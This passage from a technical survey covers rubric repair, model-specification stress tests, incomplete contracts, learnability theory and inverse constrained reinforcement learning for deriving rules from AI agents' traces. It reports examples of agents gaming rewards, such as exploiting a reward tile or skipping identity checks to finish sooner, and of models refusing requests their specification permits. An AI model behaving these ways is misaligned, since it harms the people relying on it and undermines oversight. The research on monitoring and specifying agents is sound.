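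RubricCraft automates this comparison with several language models. It collects attempts from different models and settings so that they vary, and a grader gives a verdict with evidence for every attempt on every criterion. An analyser then searches the resulting grid for four kinds of fault:

- **Incomplete rubric:** attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion covers the difference.
- **Unfair criterion:** attempts that do what the user wanted still fail it.
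- **Uncheckable criterion:** the grader can't base a verdict on the evidence, so repeated grading gives different results.
- **Uninformative criterion:** every attempt passes, or every attempt fails.

Another model edits the rubric, and the grader applies the new version. RubricCraft does not delete a criterion merely because every attempt passes it, since every attempt may also pass a necessary safety rule. Similarly, the ban on editing contact details is worth keeping in the refund agent's contract even if the agent has never tried to edit them.

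Hasanbeig and colleagues evaluated RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. They compared its rubrics with simple ones that a language model wrote from only the task and the starting workbook. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for the simple rubrics. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, RubricCraft's rubrics failed none and the simple rubrics failed 2.6%.

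These figures don't show that comparing attempts helps. The rubrics behind them drew on only one attempt per task, and the model that wrote them could see how the reference solution differed from the starting workbook. The rubrics also did about as well before any repair, and in a separate test they passed 32.7% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs before repair and 32.1% after. The gain therefore came from a better prompt and access to the reference solution, which someone writing an agent contract usually doesn't have.

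A smaller experiment did use varied attempts. From the same starting rubrics, repairs based on attempts from all three models changed 29 and repairs based on one attempt changed 30, but only nine rubrics changed both times. On 27 tasks where the varied attempts led to a repair, the rubrics' coverage of the benchmark's required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Hasanbeig and colleagues then audited 19 repairs that the single attempt had not prompted, and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. They also found errors in the reference solution for 11 of the 19 tasks.

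This is modest support for the idea that differences between attempts reveal faults in a rubric. The auditors were software agents, and the repairs were not tested on held-out data. Repairing rubrics with varied attempts also raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs that passed, from 32.7% to 40.6%. Some of the increase comes from correcting bad reference solutions, but some comes from accepting real mistakes, including an error that all three models had made. Similarly, comparing versions of the refund agent won't reveal a missing identity check if every version skips it.

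### Disagreement between models and gaps in written rules

AI companies publish model specifications, which are rules for their models and are much broader than a rubric for a spreadsheet. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in these specifications by finding requests that different models handle differently, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They reasoned that unclear rules make the training signal inconsistent, so models trained on them will resolve the same conflict differently.

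The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in conversations with Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from these and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Following that instruction conflicts with giving sound business advice. The researchers also added versions that leaned towards one value or the other, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

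Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale running from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated classifier placed every answer on the scale for both values. The disagreement score is

*D* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high. If six models score 1 on a value and the other six score 4, *D* reaches that threshold. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

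Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's April 2025 specification, which they describe as the only detailed one then public, to test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification, and the study used the majority verdict. The table counts "ambiguous" verdicts as failures, and each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

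| Scenarios | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most for the quality of the rules. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, perhaps no answer could have complied. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found rules that conflict in this way. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, the model breaks a rule whether it answers or refuses.

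Five models from one company may share faults from their training, so a failure common to all five doesn't prove there is a contradiction in the rules. Even where the OpenAI models disagreed most often, at least one complied in about 95% of scenarios, so scenarios where compliance seemed impossible were uncommon. The scenarios were built to create conflict, so these percentages don't estimate how often the rules fail in ordinary use.

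The scenarios in the bottom row (17.9%) suggest another weakness, because the models behaved very differently in them, yet the judges found every answer compliant. In one, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence in a dangerous area. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested lawful ways to stay safe and others only refused. The specification did not distinguish the helpful refusals from the bare ones. That may be a gap, or the company may be content with either. A shop owner faces the same choice when two versions of an agent both refuse an invalid refund, but only one tells the customer how to appeal.

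Looking for disagreement between models also misses the faults they share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the specification's rules that no topic is off limits and that the model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion, although the refusals seemed to follow its rules on factual accuracy. The compliance check found this conflict, which a search for disagreement alone would have missed.

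### Why contracts between people have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies to AI what economists and legal scholars have long studied about agreements that don't cover everything. The theoretical ideal is a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but in practice people can't write one. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

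The table gives four of the reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect, with invented examples from the refund shop.

| Why the contract has a gap | Example |
|---|---|
| The drafters fail to foresee a circumstance. | A customer returns a kettle that was bought with someone else's gift card. |
| Working out and writing every term costs too much. | Ten yes-or-no facts about a refund already give 1,024 combinations. |
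| The enforcer can't observe or verify a fact at reasonable cost. | Nobody can tell whether the kettle broke before or after delivery. |
| The drafters expect to know more later. | The shop is about to sell abroad and doesn't yet know what disputes will follow. |

More effort from the drafters would help with the first two reasons, but it would not reveal the broken kettle's history. In the fourth case, it can be better to leave a gap, which economists call planned renegotiation. This is an argument for discovery, because a rule written after some foreign sales may be better than a guess made before them. But the shop must operate with the gap until then. That is tolerable if the likely mistake is an unnecessary $20 refund, and much less so if the agent could hand a customer's account to a thief.

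People manage with incomplete contracts because they don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path after it has been trained, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. Courts and social customs have in effect added a term to the contract, and both parties knew they would when they signed it.

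Adding a clause about vases would not solve the general problem. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the worker should perhaps let the vase break, but perhaps not if the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligning AI with human aims will require systems that can consult outside norms as the worker does. They argue by analogy and offer no experimental evidence. Their argument also concerns reward functions, which have to put a value on everything the agent might do, whereas a behavioural contract can leave most actions to the agent's discretion.

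Today's language models learn from human writing, so they may well avoid the vase even if no clause requires it. But they don't all fill gaps in the same way. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth and OpenAI models efficiency. While an employer and a worker can both guess roughly what a court would decide, a shop that replaces one model with another may change the unwritten part of its contract without noticing.

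Economists also study who should decide when a contract doesn't cover a case. In a firm, the owner usually has that authority. The refund agent's contract could give staff that authority, with a clause that sends them every case the other clauses don't cover. This is safer than letting the agent improvise, but a program still has to recognise that a case is not covered, and someone has to pay for the staff's time.

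Enforcing only the measurable clauses can also worsen behaviour that the contract leaves unwritten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic models in which rewarding a task that is easy to measure pulls effort away from one that isn't. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A similar problem would arise if developers trained or tuned an agent to improve its compliance score. The agent might then send every confirmation on time while giving customers worse advice. A runtime monitor doesn't create this problem by itself, because its scores don't change a model whose training is fixed.

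### Obvious clauses and clauses that need judgement

Some clauses are still easy to choose. The dietitians knew their limits on sugar before reading any answers, and GPT-4, given only the prompt, proposed most of the criteria EvalGen's users wanted. The refund shop's identity check is just as obvious, and a program can easily enforce it.

Enforcing a clause can also be hard when it needs judgement. Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen, without outside participants, on 84 summaries of medical conversations, which had to leave out personal information, and 100 product descriptions, which had to leave out negative reviews. They chose the criteria, and two of the researchers graded every output. EvalGen then built its checks from 16 of those grades for each set.

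| Outputs | Method | Number of checks | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries | EvalGen, criteria chosen by people | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical summaries | SPADE, criteria chosen automatically | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen, criteria chosen by people | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE, criteria chosen automatically | 9 | 49% | 39% |

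SPADE, an earlier system, chooses criteria without human help. On the product descriptions, a smaller set of checks based on criteria people chose caught many more bad outputs than SPADE's did. This supports the view that choosing criteria well matters, but the comparison isn't clean because the two systems also select their checks differently. Even with criteria chosen by the people who graded the outputs, two-thirds of the bad medical summaries got through. The checks for product descriptions wrongly flagged 39% of the good ones, far too many for a monitor that blocks what it flags. The figures don't separate missing criteria from bad checks, so we can't tell which was the bigger problem.

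Hasanbeig and colleagues compared better evidence with better criteria more directly, and in their experiment the two helped the grader about equally. The grader first read workbooks that contained formulas but no calculated values, and then copies in which Excel had filled in the values. With RubricCraft's rubrics, the share of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs that the grader passed fell by 16 to 18 percentage points when the values were present. Using a RubricCraft rubric instead of a simple one lowered that share by about 15 points.

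Judges also disagree when they have the same evidence and the same rules. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found fault with about 36%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A monitor that relied on one of these judges would block many responses that another judge would allow.

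Some of this disagreement arises because the rules leave questions undecided. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. The judge o3 classified this as financial advice without the required disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as education. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different readings of the specification rather than from carelessness. A more capable judge might apply either reading more consistently, but the company would still have to decide whether a teaching example needs a disclaimer.

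## What theory says observed behaviour can reveal

Traces can't show whether a teaching example needs a disclaimer. But many clauses don't require such a judgement, and for those the question is how much a collection of traces can establish without anyone's help. In the 1960s, mathematicians studied a version of this question, whether a learner who hears only correct sentences can work out the grammar. Robotics researchers later asked whether a learner can infer a rule from the extra effort an expert makes to follow it.

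### Learning from permitted sequences

*Language Identification in the Limit* (Gold, 1967) treats a language as a set of strings. For an agent, each string is a sequence of tool calls, and the language is the set of sequences that the contract permits. The learner starts with a class of candidate languages that includes the correct one. It receives strings from the correct language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language. If, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, it has identified the language in the limit. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

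Gold proved that no learner, even with unlimited time and error-free examples, can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

A smaller class shows how the proof works. Suppose the order database sometimes times out, and the learner has to find out how many times the agent may try the lookup. The candidates are "at most one try", "at most two tries" and so on without end, plus "any number of tries". An opponent who chooses the order of the traces can defeat any learner:

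1. The opponent shows traces with one try, over and over. If the limit is one, the learner will never see anything else, so at some point it has to guess "at most one".
2. The opponent adds traces with two tries and repeats both kinds until the learner guesses "at most two".
3. The opponent continues in the same way with three tries, four tries and so on.

The learner keeps changing its guess forever. But the full series contains every number of tries, so it is a fair presentation of the unlimited rule, "any number of tries", and a learner that could identify that rule would eventually settle on it. A learner that can identify every limit therefore can't identify the unlimited rule.

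The learner could instead guess "any number" at the start and keep to it. If the true limit is three, no permitted trace will ever prove it wrong. Likewise, an agent eventually exposes a contract clause that is too strict by doing something acceptable that the clause forbids, but only a trace marked as forbidden can expose a clause that is too loose, and positive examples include none. Gold also showed that labels remove the difficulty for a wide range of languages. If the learner sees every string marked as permitted or forbidden, it can keep guessing the first candidate on a full list that fits the labels so far, because some labelled string will eventually rule out each wrong candidate.

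The impossibility result covers the regular languages, which are the ones a finite automaton can recognise. ContrAgent, the enforcement system of Xiao and colleagues, turns its clauses into such automata, so no method could learn every contract of that kind from permitted traces alone. Real runs have a maximum length, so the number of possible sequences is finite and the theorem does not apply. A learner can then permit exactly the sequences it has seen, but it will forbid acceptable behaviour until it has seen every permitted sequence. With six tools and up to ten calls, there are more than 72 million possible sequences.

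### Fewer candidates, or a teacher who answers questions

Angluin (1980), in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data*, worked out when positive examples are enough. Each candidate language *L* must contain a finite set of strings, called a tell-tale, that no strictly smaller candidate within *L* also contains, and there must be a procedure for listing it. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess *L* without being too loose. For "at most three tries", the trace with three tries is a tell-tale. "Any number of tries" has none, because any finite collection of traces also fits some finite limit, which is stricter. If "any number of tries" is not a candidate, the learner succeeds by guessing that the limit is the largest number of tries it has seen.

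A miner that fills in a template narrows the candidates in this way. With six tools, the template "every *X* has an earlier *Y*" yields 30 possible clauses and so a finite number of possible contracts, and every finite class meets Angluin's condition. The miner will eventually find the right contract if the template can express it, every permitted sequence appears in the traces and no forbidden sequence does. A template about tool order can't express "check identity unless the refund is under $20". The refund agent's traces also break the last condition, because they include three runs without the identity check that its owner wants.

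In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin instead gives the learner a teacher who answers two kinds of question. For an agent, the teacher would be whoever oversees it.

- **Membership query:** the learner picks a sequence and asks whether it belongs to the language. The overseer would look at a trace, possibly one that no agent has ever produced, such as "look up order, refund, confirm", and decide whether it is acceptable.
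- **Equivalence query:** the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. The overseer would review the whole draft contract and, if it is wrong, supply a trace that it misjudges.

Angluin's algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton after at most as many proposals as the automaton has states. The rule "no refund before an identity check" needs three states (not yet checked, checked, and violated), so the algorithm needs at most three proposals. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

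Membership queries fill the gap that Gold identified, because the learner can ask about a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Equivalence queries are much harder for people to answer, since an owner who could spot every fault in a draft contract would have little need for the algorithm. Angluin showed that random tests can replace them if an approximately correct answer is enough. For a single draft, if the overseer agrees with its verdict on all 299 randomly chosen traces, the team can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 1% of traces chosen the same way. The theory also assumes a teacher who is always right and never changes their mind, but the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study changed their criteria as they graded.

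### How much a clean record proves

Gold's learner has an unlimited supply of examples, but a team may have only a few hundred runs. Suppose an agent has completed 300 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, there would still be a 4.9% chance of seeing no violations (0.99³⁰⁰). The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates this bound, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand at the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs.

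The same arithmetic applies to legitimate actions. If a proper refund requires some unusual step in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that the step never appears in 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). A miner that prohibits any action absent from those runs would then forbid that step.

| Number of runs | Highest violation rate that a clean record allows, at 95% confidence | Chance that a legitimate action needed in 1% of runs has never appeared |
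|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

A business usually has many such unusual steps. If it has ten, each needed independently in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one never appears in 100 runs is about 99%. A miner that forbids every step it hasn't seen will then almost certainly forbid one the business needs.

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent runs drawn from the conditions the agent will face later. Runs of one model with one prompt share faults, and 300 runs from a week in which no fraudster wrote to the shop don't show how the agent treats fraudsters. The figures also apply only to a single event. One of the experiments on agent traces covered later includes a bound on the number of samples needed to learn a whole automaton.

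### Inferring a rule from a detour

Counting treats all unseen actions alike. Suppose that in 300 runs an agent has never edited a customer's contact details and never skipped the identity check. Both counts are zero, but skipping the check would have saved a step every time, while editing the details would have gained nothing. An agent that keeps passing up an easy gain probably has a reason, and constraint inference uses this kind of evidence.

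*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The agent gets more reward the sooner it arrives, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. A learner that knows the reward and sees the expert's route can't deduce that there is a lion, but it can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits.

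The formal setting is a constrained decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward *r* for each action in each state, a cost *c* for each action in each state, and a budget *α*. An agent's policy, *π*, is its rule for choosing actions. The expert solves this problem:

maximise *J*(*π*) subject to *J*ᶜ(*π*) ≤ *α*

Here *J* is the expected total reward and *J*ᶜ the expected total cost, with later steps counting for less. If *α* is 0, the constraint is hard and the agent may never take an action that has a cost. If *α* is above 0, the constraint is soft and the agent may incur some cost on average. Bhardwaj's soft clauses instead limit how long a lapse may last. For the refund agent, the state would be everything that has happened in the run so far, and a refund without an identity check would have a cost.

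Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to behave well under a given reward and cost. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the cost from the reward and an expert's behaviour.

### A worked example

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraints that make the expert's behaviour most probable. They use the maximum-entropy model from earlier work, in which the expert favours routes with high reward but doesn't always take the best one. Under a set of constraints *C*, the probability of a route *ξ* with total reward *R*(*ξ*) is

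*P*(*ξ* | *C*) = e^(*βR*(*ξ*)) / *Z*(*C*)

if the route breaks no constraint, and 0 if it breaks one. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e^(*βR*) over all the routes that *C* permits, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number *β* describes competence. At 0 the expert chooses at random, and as *β* grows the expert comes closer to always picking the best route.

Adding a constraint that the expert never broke makes the denominator *Z* smaller without changing the numerator, so the expert's route becomes more probable. The best constraint rules out the set of routes with the highest total probability among those the expert did not take.

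In this invented grid, an expert has to get from the start to the goal.

| Top left | Top middle | Top right |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Centre | **Goal** |
| Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |

The expert can move up, down, left or right. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and *β* is 1. No route visits a cell twice, so there are nine possible routes. The direct route takes two moves, but the expert goes along the top row, which takes four.

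| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7.3% |
| Bottom left | 6 | 8.7% |
| Bottom middle | 4 | 9.6% |
| Centre | 2 | 50% |
| Centre and bottom middle | 1 | 100% |
| Any cell in the top row | – | 0% |

Forbidding the centre makes the expert's route almost seven times as probable. The expert also never entered the bottom cells, but forbidding one of them explains little, because using them would not have saved any moves. The same reasoning could distinguish two patterns in the refund shop's traces. An identity check takes an extra step, so an efficient agent that always performs one is probably required to. Looking up the order before checking identity takes no longer than the reverse order, so that habit is weak evidence of a rule.

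The method can still infer too many forbidden cells. Forbidding the bottom middle cell as well as the centre again doubles the probability of each trip along the top row, so five such trips are 32 times as probable (2⁵) as they are with only the centre forbidden. The bottom row may be dangerous too, or this expert may always turn left. The model treats the trips as independent choices, so it can't represent a habit.

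One trip along the bottom row would rule out the extra constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for finding such trips by choosing start and goal points for the expert's next demonstration. Like Angluin's queries, this lets the learner request information it lacks. In the grid, it could request a demonstration from the bottom left cell to the bottom right. Demonstrations of several tasks can also help rule out extra constraints, and *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) infers one constraint from all of them together.

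### Searching for the smallest explanation

If the search may forbid any combination of states and actions, the most probable answer is always to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature of the environment at a time. Their algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that removes the most probability from the other routes without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed routes. Finding the best set of constraints would take too long on large problems, but this algorithm removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

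The stopping threshold determines how readily the algorithm adds constraints. In the small grid, Scobee and Sastry's threshold would let the algorithm forbid the bottom row as well as the centre, even after a single demonstration.

They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom right corner would have no reason to make that move, so its absence was not evidence of a ban. The method could likewise miss a ban on editing contact details if the recorded agent had no reason to edit them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the algorithm reproduced the observed routes closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

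Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, and the algorithm then correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It also marked three clear cells as blocked and missed some blocked ones. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but might also have marked more clear cells as blocked.

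### A learned constraint for larger problems

Checking each state separately is impossible for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network, *ζ*, which gives each action in each state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Their algorithm works on two levels:

1. **Inner level:** train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while respecting the current constraint.
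2. **Outer level:** compare the policy's steps with the expert's, then adjust *ζ* so that it scores the expert's steps higher and the policy's other steps lower.

The two levels alternate until the policy behaves like the expert. On the grid, the first policy would go through the centre. The outer level would lower the centre's score because the expert never goes there, and the next policy would go round it. A penalty on low scores discourages unnecessary constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the outer level as training a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's.

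In one experiment, an agent was supposed to drive round a track collecting rewards, but could earn more by stepping back and forth over a single reward tile. The method learned to avoid this cheat from an expert that drove round as intended. It also learned from simulated robots to stay out of a forbidden region behind the starting point. A simpler method based on imitation did equally well on these tests.

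The imitation method did much worse when Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned from a four-legged robot to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a robot that moves as a point. With constraints from the two-level method, the new robots performed as well as experts. With constraints from the imitation method or a plain classifier, they broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without knowing the rules, because those constraints forbade too much. Counting violations alone would not have revealed this problem.

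The constraint this method learns depends only on the current state and action. It can therefore represent the clause "check identity before refunding" only if the designer includes in the state whether the agent has checked identity.

### Telling a rule from a preference

The grid example assumed that the expert cares only about the number of moves. A learner that doesn't know the reward can't rule out that the expert merely dislikes the centre cell. If that dislike were equivalent to ten extra moves, the expert would cross the centre only about once in 3,800 trips, which looks almost exactly like a ban. But the difference matters when conditions change. If both detours grew to 20 moves, an expert who disliked the centre would usually cross it, while one who was forbidden to enter it would still go around.

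*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the fewest constraints that fit. This assumption is hard to apply to a language-model agent. Its instructions may mention speed, accuracy and politeness, but there is usually no formula for how it trades them off, so the learner can't calculate what the agent gave up by taking a longer route.

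Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem of inferring an unknown reward when the constraint is known. They prove that, under mild conditions, a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward includes a suitable penalty. Behaviour in one setting therefore can't show whether an agent has a constraint or a penalty in its reward.

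Their simplest example has a single state and two actions, A and B. B's reward is 2 higher than A's, but a constraint allows the expert to choose B at most 75% of the time. The expert chooses actions with higher rewards more often, but does not always choose the best one. Without the constraint it would choose B 88% of the time, so the constraint holds the share at 75%. The table adds two other explanations for the same behaviour.

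| Explanation | Share of B observed | Share of B with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| B pays 2 more, with a 75% limit | 75% | 88% |
| B pays 5 more, with a 75% limit | 75% | 99% |
| B pays 1.1 more, with no limit | 75% | 75% |

The main theorem describes every reward that could explain an expert's behaviour. When a constraint is holding the expert back, these include rewards that make the restricted action more attractive by any amount. A second theorem shows that the learner must recover the true reward exactly, apart from a constant added everywhere, if the learned reward is to predict the right behaviour after any small change in how actions lead to states and at any level of the constraint. Demonstrations from one environment can't achieve this when the possible rewards are unrestricted, but they can if the learner knows in advance that the reward belongs to a suitably narrow family.

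These theorems don't directly cover a learner that also doesn't know the constraint, but that learner has even less information. The theorems give a reason to distrust clauses mined from one deployment. An agent that never refunds more than $200 may be obeying a cap or may have had no larger claims worth paying, and the difference will appear only after the shop changes its products or prices.

Extra knowledge can make exact recovery possible. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, consider linear limits, such as a maximum speed or a straight wall. If the learner knows how many limits there are and when each one held the expert back, it can find them by solving a set of linear equations, given enough different moments. Similarly, if the learner knows that a cap reduced a $250 refund to $200, that one case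 reveals the cap, which twenty smaller refunds could not do. Papadimitriou and Li call it a strong assumption that the learner knows this much, and also offer an approximate method that doesn't need it.

A learner can also act safely without finding the true constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) presents a method that guarantees safety when the learner doesn't know the experts' rewards. If two policies each stay within a safety limit on average, choosing between them at random does too, so the learner can combine safe demonstrations in any proportions. The method is cautious because it won't use safe options outside those combinations.

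### How well the methods do on benchmarks

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway-driving task. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe, so the researchers set the rules and trained artificial experts to follow them. On the highway, the car had to stay at or below 40 metres per second in one test and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in another. Each method received only the experts' demonstrations and the reward. The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the hidden rule in 100 test runs.

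| Task | Imitation method | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The maximum-entropy column shows results for Anwar and colleagues' method. The last column shows results for Liu and colleagues' own method, which keeps a range of possible constraints instead of settling on one. No method was consistently best. Even choosing the best method for each task after seeing the results would leave violations in 14% to 42% of runs on four of the seven tasks. The imitation method had the fewest violations on the highway, but this was partly because it drove badly, earning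 far less reward than the others.

These rules were simple limits on position, speed or distance, and the methods had the correct reward. Contracts for agents include ordering rules and conditions on money and identity, and the reward is usually unknown. The benchmark therefore doesn't support using an inferred constraint as a blocking clause without further tests.

Anwar and colleagues score a run by multiplying the scores of its steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to correct weaknesses in this method, which they argue can be both too strict and too lax. A run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 gets a total of only 0.37, so a long and reasonable run looks unsafe. But a single step with a score of 0.5 only halves a run's weight in the likelihood, and when *β* is 1, an extra reward of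 0.7 cancels that out. An agent could therefore take a large risk for a small gain.

Their algorithm, SafeQIL, values each step separately. A step in an unfamiliar state brings a penalty instead of its usual reward, but the agent can still gain by returning to states like the expert's. They prove that if a yes-or-no test separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones, an undemonstrated step can't appear more valuable than the nearest demonstrated ones. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails when the test gives a probability, and SafeQIL has to learn its test from data. It also treats familiarity as a sign of safety, so, like the miner, it has difficulty with legitimate actions that the expert happened not to need.

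People can also provide evidence through preferences, by comparing two runs and saying which is safer instead of demonstrating a task. The usual statistical model of such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two runs' scores into a probability that a person will prefer one of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that this model underestimates risk. The model fits safety costs poorly because a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. The paper's method, PbCRL, reportedly beat earlier ones on both safety and reward. An overseer comparing traces might likewise prefer a polite run to a curt one and an honest refund to a fraudulent one, but a contract has to reflect how much worse the fraud is than the curtness.

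### When the recorded agent is not an expert

Constraint inference assumes that the demonstrator pursues the reward competently and follows the rules. But when a team mines its own agent's traces, the agent often does neither reliably, which may be why the team wants a contract.

How strongly a detour suggests a constraint depends on the agent's competence. In the small grid, one trip along the top row makes a ban on the centre 30 times as likely as no constraint if *β* is 2, and about seven times if *β* is 1. An agent that picked routes at random would still give a ratio of 4.5, because the ban leaves fewer routes to choose from. If the learner overestimates the agent's competence, it will infer rules from the agent's mistakes. For example, an agent may never hand cases to staff because the description of that tool is confusing. A learner that assumes the agent would have gained by handing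 cases over will infer that doing so is banned, even though the owner wants it.

Violations cause the opposite error. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If a single demonstration crosses the centre cell, it has zero probability under a ban on that cell, so the method can never propose the ban, however many other trips go round. One refund without an identity check would likewise prevent the method from learning the identity rule. Removing the bad runs first would solve this, but only if someone knows which runs are bad.

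Methods that tolerate some violations reduce the problem but don't solve it. Liu and colleagues added random actions to their experts' behaviour so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learned policies broke the rules more often as the share rose. The maximum-entropy method performed best, but it too deteriorated sharply at 80%. Random violations are also the easier case, because they don't usually increase the agent's reward. An agent that skips identity checks to finish sooner does increase its reward, so it behaves just as the model predicts it would if there were no rule.

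The staff who handled the shop's refunds before the agent did may be better demonstrators. Their records come closer to what constraint inference requires, though they are imperfect too. For example, an employee who recognises a regular customer's voice may reasonably skip the identity check, but the log won't include the reason.

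## Experiments on mining rules from ordinary software

Programs in everyday use are usually better examples to learn rules from than a new agent. They have passed tests, and users complain when they fail, so what they regularly do is a fair guide to what they should do. Software researchers have mined rules from such programs since the 1990s, and their experiments give some idea of how many mined rules are wrong and how well people can spot the wrong ones.

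### Daikon: checking a menu of candidate rules

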